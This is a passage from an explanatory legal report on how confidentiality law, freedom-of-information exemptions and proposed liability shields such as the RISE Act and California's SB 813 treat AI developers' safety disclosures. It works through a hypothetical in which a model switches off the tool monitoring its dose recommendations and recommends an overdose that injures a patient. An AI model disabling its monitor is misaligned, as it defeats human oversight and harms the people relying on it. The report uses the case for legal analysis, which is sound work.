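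The main legal protection for what a developer shares is the duty of confidence, which English judges developed without a statute. It applies when someone receives non-public information in circumstances that show it is confidential. The developer can sue the government to prevent a breach or to recover damages after one.

Courts do not enforce the duty when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in confidentiality. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), former employees leaked a manufacturer's internal papers that cast doubt on a breath-testing machine the police used to convict drivers. The Court of Appeal let a newspaper publish them because the machine's errors could lead to wrongful convictions. Part A would be similar if the developer released the model without fixing it and hospitals came to rely on it.

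The public interest can also justify passing a report to a regulator. In *Woolgar v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (1999), the police had interviewed the matron of a nursing home about a patient's death but brought no charges. The Court of Appeal allowed them to give the confidential interview to the nursing regulator, but said the police should normally warn the person first. The institute could use similar reasoning to justify sending part A to the Competition and Markets Authority, which can fine companies that mislead consumers.

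### Exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act 2000

Anyone can request information from a British government department, which normally has 20 working days to respond. Several exemptions could apply to the institute's records.

| Section | What it covers | Does the department also weigh the public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Information obtained from someone else, if its release would be a breach of confidence that someone could sue over | No, but the public interest helps to decide whether there is a breach |
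| 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests | Yes |
| 24 | Information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes |
| 23 | Information from or about the intelligence agencies | No |
| 27 | Information whose release would be likely to harm foreign relations, and confidential information from another state | Yes |
| 22A | Continuing research that someone plans to publish, if early release would cause harm | Yes |
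| 35 and 36 | The development of government policy, and frank internal advice | Yes |

Section 41 suits the memo best because the information doesn't have to be commercial. But like Exemption 4, it doesn't cover what the government's own staff discover, so officials would have to protect the institute's test findings under another exemption, such as the one for research or national security.

The act does not give the developer a right to object before release. Official guidance encourages departments to consult companies, but a developer that disagreed with the Cabinet Office would have to go to court. The requester can challenge a decision more easily, by complaining to the Information Commissioner and then appealing to a tribunal.

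No ruling on a request for the institute's agreements or test results seems to be public. The closest guide for the agreements is *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), about a deal between a council-owned airport and the airline Ryanair. The council refused to release the terms, relying on sections 41 and 43. The tribunal held that section 41 did not apply because the council had agreed the terms with Ryanair, not obtained them from it. It accepted that release could cause commercial harm but decided that the public interest in release outweighed that harm.

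On that reasoning, section 41 probably wouldn't protect the institute's agreement with a developer, although it could protect a technical annex that the developer wrote. The public interest in disclosure might be weaker than in *Derry*, where the public was paying for the airport. A journalist could reply that the public needs to know whether a developer can prevent the institute from publishing a dangerous result.

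### The example memo in both systems

Part A, the finding, is not a serious incident under the EU code, because the test harmed nobody. The developer could keep it from the AI Office for now. But if the developer signs the code and releases the model in Europe, its Model Report will have to include any part of the finding that is relevant to systemic risk. Part B, the test method, would go into the same report. In Britain, the developer would not have to submit either part. If it chose to, section 41 would probably protect both.

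The EU code does not require all of part C at release, but the AI Office can ask for a detailed description of the model architecture, and a serious incident would require an analysis of its cause. The commercial-interest exception should protect the training details from a records request. Sections 41 and 43 should do the same in Britain.

The code doesn't require a report about the outsiders in part D if they only asked the model questions. Names and network addresses can be personal data, which both public-records laws protect. The developer also needs a lawful reason to send the list. Protecting its systems is probably enough, provided that the list leaves out people who weren't involved in the copying.

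Neither system gives the memo an evidentiary privilege. An English court can order the developer to disclose its own copy to people who sue it. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, lets injured people seek relevant evidence from a manufacturer once they have shown a plausible claim. Patients harmed by the model could use the directive to request the memo, although the court must protect trade secrets. The hospital could not, because the directive compensates only individuals.

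### When one government passes the memo to another

The AI Office may share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The British institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, test models but don't regulate companies, so they may not qualify. The FTC fits the wording better but would still need such an arrangement. The clause therefore applies most clearly to regulators, the agencies a developer would least want to receive the memo. The AI Office could instead rely on its general freedom to exchange information and warnings, but asking for the developer's consent would be safer.

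Once the memo crosses a border, the recipient's public-records law applies. If CAISI sent it to the British institute in confidence, section 27 would protect it as information from another state, subject to the public interest. If the British institute sent it to CAISI, the developer could still use Exemption 4 of FOIA, because an American appeals court held in *Stone v. Export-Import Bank* (1977) that a foreign government agency counts as a "person". Oddly, CAISI might be unable to use Exemption 4 for a fault its own staff discovered, but could try to use it for the same fault if the British institute had found it, provided that the finding was commercial.

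*UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* describes a memorandum of understanding from May 2026, in which the British institute also agreed to share information about advanced models and research findings with its Australian counterpart. Australia's public-records law exempts information that a foreign government communicates in confidence, but the law would not stop a minister from tabling the memo in parliament, as happened with the Medicare emails.

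A developer isn't a party to agreements between governments and usually can't enforce them, so the engineer should set her own conditions when she sends the memo. She could forbid the institute to pass it on without written consent, require notice of any records request, and provide a shorter version, without part C, that officials may share abroad. English law would probably hold the institute to those conditions, except where another law or the public interest required disclosure. A foreign agency that received the memo with the conditions attached would know it was confidential, but the developer might have no practical way to sue that agency if it published the memo.

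## Proposals that offer relief from lawsuits in return for disclosure

Most of the protections described so far cover a safety report, not the harm it describes. Since 2025, three proposals have offered AI developers some relief from lawsuits over harm in return for different kinds of openness. A Senate bill offers this relief to developers that publish details of their models, OpenAI proposed voluntary federal reviews, and a California bill relied on private auditors. Only the California bill has become law, and by then it had lost most of the legal benefit it offered developers.

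### Who the RISE Act would protect

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a duty to be transparent.

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors that its product makes when a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. A learned professional is a licensed person, such as a doctor or lawyer, who owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgement. A patient couldn't sue the developer if her doctor relied on a model's wrong advice about a dose, but she could if she got the same advice from a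 chatbot at home.

The immunity extends beyond suits by clients. If an engineer used a model to design a bridge that collapsed, an injured driver probably couldn't sue the developer either. The bill also defines "developer" broadly enough to include a company that sells someone else's model under its own brand.

Lummis presents the bill as a way to divide responsibility. According to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), professionals would keep their duty to check an AI system's output and take responsibility for their advice, so the patient could still sue the doctor. But a doctor can check a dose against a reference book much more easily than she can discover that a model sometimes disables its own safeguards.

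### What a developer must publish

To qualify, the developer must provide:

- a public model card, which describes the training data sources, test methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards;
- the public model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that the model receives before a user's question, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate its answers;
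- clear documentation for professionals about known limitations, ways in which the product fails, and suitable uses.

It must publish the first two before it deploys the product, and keep them up to date. It may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing at the same time.

These rules are stricter than California's SB 53, which also allows redactions for cybersecurity and public safety. That could be a problem for part B of the example memo, the test method, which others could misuse if the developer published it in detail. However, the model card only has to be as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, so a vague description might be enough if every developer published one.

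### How a developer loses the immunity

The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Claims under state law for fraud or knowing misrepresentation also survive.

A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material way the product fails. A developer that misses the deadline loses the immunity only if the missing update caused the harm and the harm occurred after the deadline. An injured person would therefore have to prove that someone would have acted differently after reading the update.

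Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development, has criticised the bill because a company can keep its specifications secret by accepting liability. A developer whose specification would embarrass it could forgo immunity and pay occasional damages, so the public might learn little about the models it most needs to understand. The bill also gives companies that sell only to consumers no reason to publish, because the immunity covers only professional use.

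Congress has shown little interest in the bill. AIP's bill tracker, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no co-sponsors and no action after its introduction. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January.

### OpenAI's proposal of March 2025

When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) proposed a different exchange, a voluntary partnership in which companies would give the federal government information about their models and access for testing. In return, the companies would receive "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Preemption means that federal law displaces state law, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would need an act of Congress.

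In an interview reported by Insurance Journal (2025), Chris Lehane, who ran the company's global affairs, said that the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, could be the industry's main contact with the government and work with companies that volunteered their models for review.

Lummis's RISE Act would make developers inform the public, while OpenAI's proposal would have them inform the government. OpenAI also asked for "strong protections" for whatever developers shared, so a federal reviewer could see parts B and C of the memo without a rival seeing them. But a doctor choosing a model would learn nothing from the review unless the government published something.

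OpenAI didn't specify whether an injured patient could still sue. The only liability protection it described was relief from state rules, and its example of such rules was SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed. If the protection went no further, a patient could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

Relief from state rules could also reduce disclosure. If Congress had adopted OpenAI's proposal, a company that joined a partnership it was free to leave might have avoided the incident-reporting duties that states later imposed.

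OpenAI has since moved towards compulsory rules. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* still calls for the federal government to lead the testing of advanced models, but suggests building on the state laws to create one national system. In September 2026, the company urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

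### How California's SB 813 lost its liability shield

Senator Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, introduced SB 813 in 2025. Under the bill, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. The standards would have been voluntary, but his office promised "certain legal protections" to developers that met them.

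The original protection was an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. It applied if the product had a certificate at the time of the injury, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis by California Senate Judiciary Committee staff, called this "near total immunity".

The defence would have protected the developer's customers as well. In the committee's example, a company buys a certified system for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. The family can't recover damages from the company or the developer, and the only consequence in the bill is that the certifier may lose its designation.

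McNerney agreed to weaken the protection, and the bill changed several more times before it passed.

| Version | Legal benefit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | An affirmative defence for anyone sued over a certified product, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | A rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product took reasonable care |
| June 2026 | None in the Assembly committee's summary |
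| Signed, September 2026 | The fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm |

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May 2025 version, under which a court would have presumed that the developer was careful until the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. Under the agreed wording, any admissible evidence that the court found contrary could overcome the presumption. Part A of the memo could have done so because it shows that the developer knew about the fault.

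The bill stalled that year. Its sponsor, Fathom, which hoped to become one of the certifiers, said it would return with changes to the type of legal protection (Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025)). The June 2026 version would have created a state commission to write standards for auditors (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026)). The final version dropped the commission and gave that job to the state's Government Operations Agency.

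Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. OpenAI supported it. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own system before national and international standards had settled.

### What the surviving benefit is worth

The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to undergo an audit. It also provides that failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make anyone liable.

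A law firm's summary on Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, calls the meaning of "relevant to, but not conclusive of" unclear but says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause may add little to existing law. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out, when they opposed the original bill, that a company could already cite its compliance with good standards as evidence of reasonable care. The clause mainly makes it harder for a judge to exclude the audit.

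Telling a jury about an audit could also hurt the developer, because the other side could then ask what the auditor found. If the auditor had reported that the model switched off its monitor, and the developer released the model anyway, the injured person would have a stronger case than if there had been no audit.

Developers also cannot rely on the clause yet, because it covers only audits that follow a standard identified under the new law. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for designating the auditors, now called independent verification organizations.

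### What auditors may do with a developer's information

SB 813 has no general rule that auditors must keep a developer's information secret. Designated auditors must send the state an annual report on their own methods, funding and governance, not on their clients' faults. They may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. The agency must consider lapses in cybersecurity when deciding whether to remove an auditor's designation, which gives auditors some reason to protect their files.

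A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before conducting any audit needed to comply with California law, although Newsom has since ordered the agency to open the registry in 2027. The auditor gives its report to the developer, not to the state. According to Mondaq, the report must include the results, supporting documentation and measures to correct any deficiencies. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years.

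Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The official summary of the final law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), no longer lists that rule. A developer should therefore include a confidentiality clause in its contract with the auditor and require the auditor to warn it of any subpoena.

SB 813 doesn't create a public-records exemption or an evidentiary privilege, and the summary of AB 1405 doesn't mention either. If the agency obtained an auditor's papers while investigating misconduct, whether they stayed secret would probably depend on the ordinary exemptions in California's public-records law. Illinois, by contrast, expressly exempts audit reports and working papers.

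The ten-year rule also conflicts with the framework for federal regulation proposed by Anthropic, a large developer. That framework, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, would forbid evaluators to "copy, retain, or disclose" confidential information, but would otherwise leave them mostly free to publish their concerns. The ban on retaining information would leave less for a plaintiff to subpoena, but it would also make it harder to check later whether the evaluator had done its job.

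### A patient injured by the fault in part A

Suppose the developer releases the model without fixing the fault. A doctor uses it to recommend doses for a hospital patient, while a monitoring tool checks each recommendation. The model switches off the tool and recommends an overdose. The patient suffers kidney damage and sues the developer.

| Law | Her claim against the developer | Her use of the memo |
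|---|---|---|
| No special protection | She can sue for failure to take reasonable care | She can demand the memo to prove that the developer knew |
| Protection for sharing only | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless another law makes the memo privileged |
| RISE Act | Barred if the developer met the conditions and was not reckless | She can demand it to show that the developer broke a condition or was reckless |

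CISA 2015 bars lawsuits against companies for sharing cyber threat indicators. A similar bar here would not affect the patient, because she isn't complaining that the developer shared the memo.

Under the RISE Act, the first dispute would be over what counts as an "error". The overdose recommendation probably qualifies, because it is misleading and a reasonable developer could foresee that it would cause harm. Switching off the tool is less certain to qualify, but it could count as a deceptive action or as a failure to do something the developer had presented the model as able to do.

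The result would then depend on what the developer told doctors. The engineer wrote the memo before the release, so the fault was known. The developer would not meet the conditions if its documentation left the fault out, and the memo would prove that. If the documentation clearly warned doctors, the developer would probably be immune unless releasing the model at all was reckless. The patient would then have to rely on a claim against the doctor, who had ignored the warning.

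If the developer discovered the fault only after the release and never updated its documents, a patient injured 20 days after the discovery could not use the missing update to defeat the immunity. A patient injured 40 days after the discovery could do so if she proved that her doctor would have stopped using the model after reading about the fault.

The RISE Act therefore gives a developer a reason to publish part A, but no reason to report it in confidence. A private warning to CAISI would satisfy none of the conditions and would create another record of what the developer knew.

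### Whether relief buys disclosure or weakens prevention

The argument for relief starts from the fact that outsiders often can't tell why a model failed. A right to sue helps the patient less if she can't discover the fault, and a warning to her doctor might have prevented the injury. Lummis argues that predictable standards encourage safer development. Academics and civil society experts who supported the original SB 813 argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency, and that the bill would give companies an incentive to follow them.

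The Senate committee's staff replied that immunity removes the most important incentive. A developer that might have to pay for an injury has a financial reason to keep looking for faults after release, but a certified developer has little reason to do more than the certificate requires. A customer might avoid investigating a certified product so that nobody could later show that the customer had caused harm intentionally. Certifiers that compete for clients might also lower their standards.

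These objections are weaker against the RISE Act, which excludes recklessness from its protection and requires updates. But the act has a similar weakness, because it requires developers to warn doctors only about "known" failures. A developer that tests less will know of fewer failures, and a patient would have to prove that it was reckless, not merely careless, in not knowing about the others.

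Consumer and child-advocacy groups that opposed SB 813 suggested the simpler solution of regulating AI developers like the makers of other dangerous products. A legislature that can require disclosure doesn't need to give up other people's legal claims to get it. SB 53 already makes developers of the largest models publish transparency reports and gives them no immunity in return. For those developers, the RISE Act would mainly add the model specification and the documentation for professionals. It could produce more new disclosure from developers of smaller models, which SB 53 doesn't cover.

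Nobody has tested either argument on AI, because no law has offered developers immunity on these terms. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, most of which said legal protection was a very important reason for working with patient safety organizations. That protection covers the hospital's analysis, but the patient can still sue. If AI developers respond the same way, a privilege for the explanation of the fault (part C) could encourage them to share it without leaving the injured patient to pay for her own treatment.
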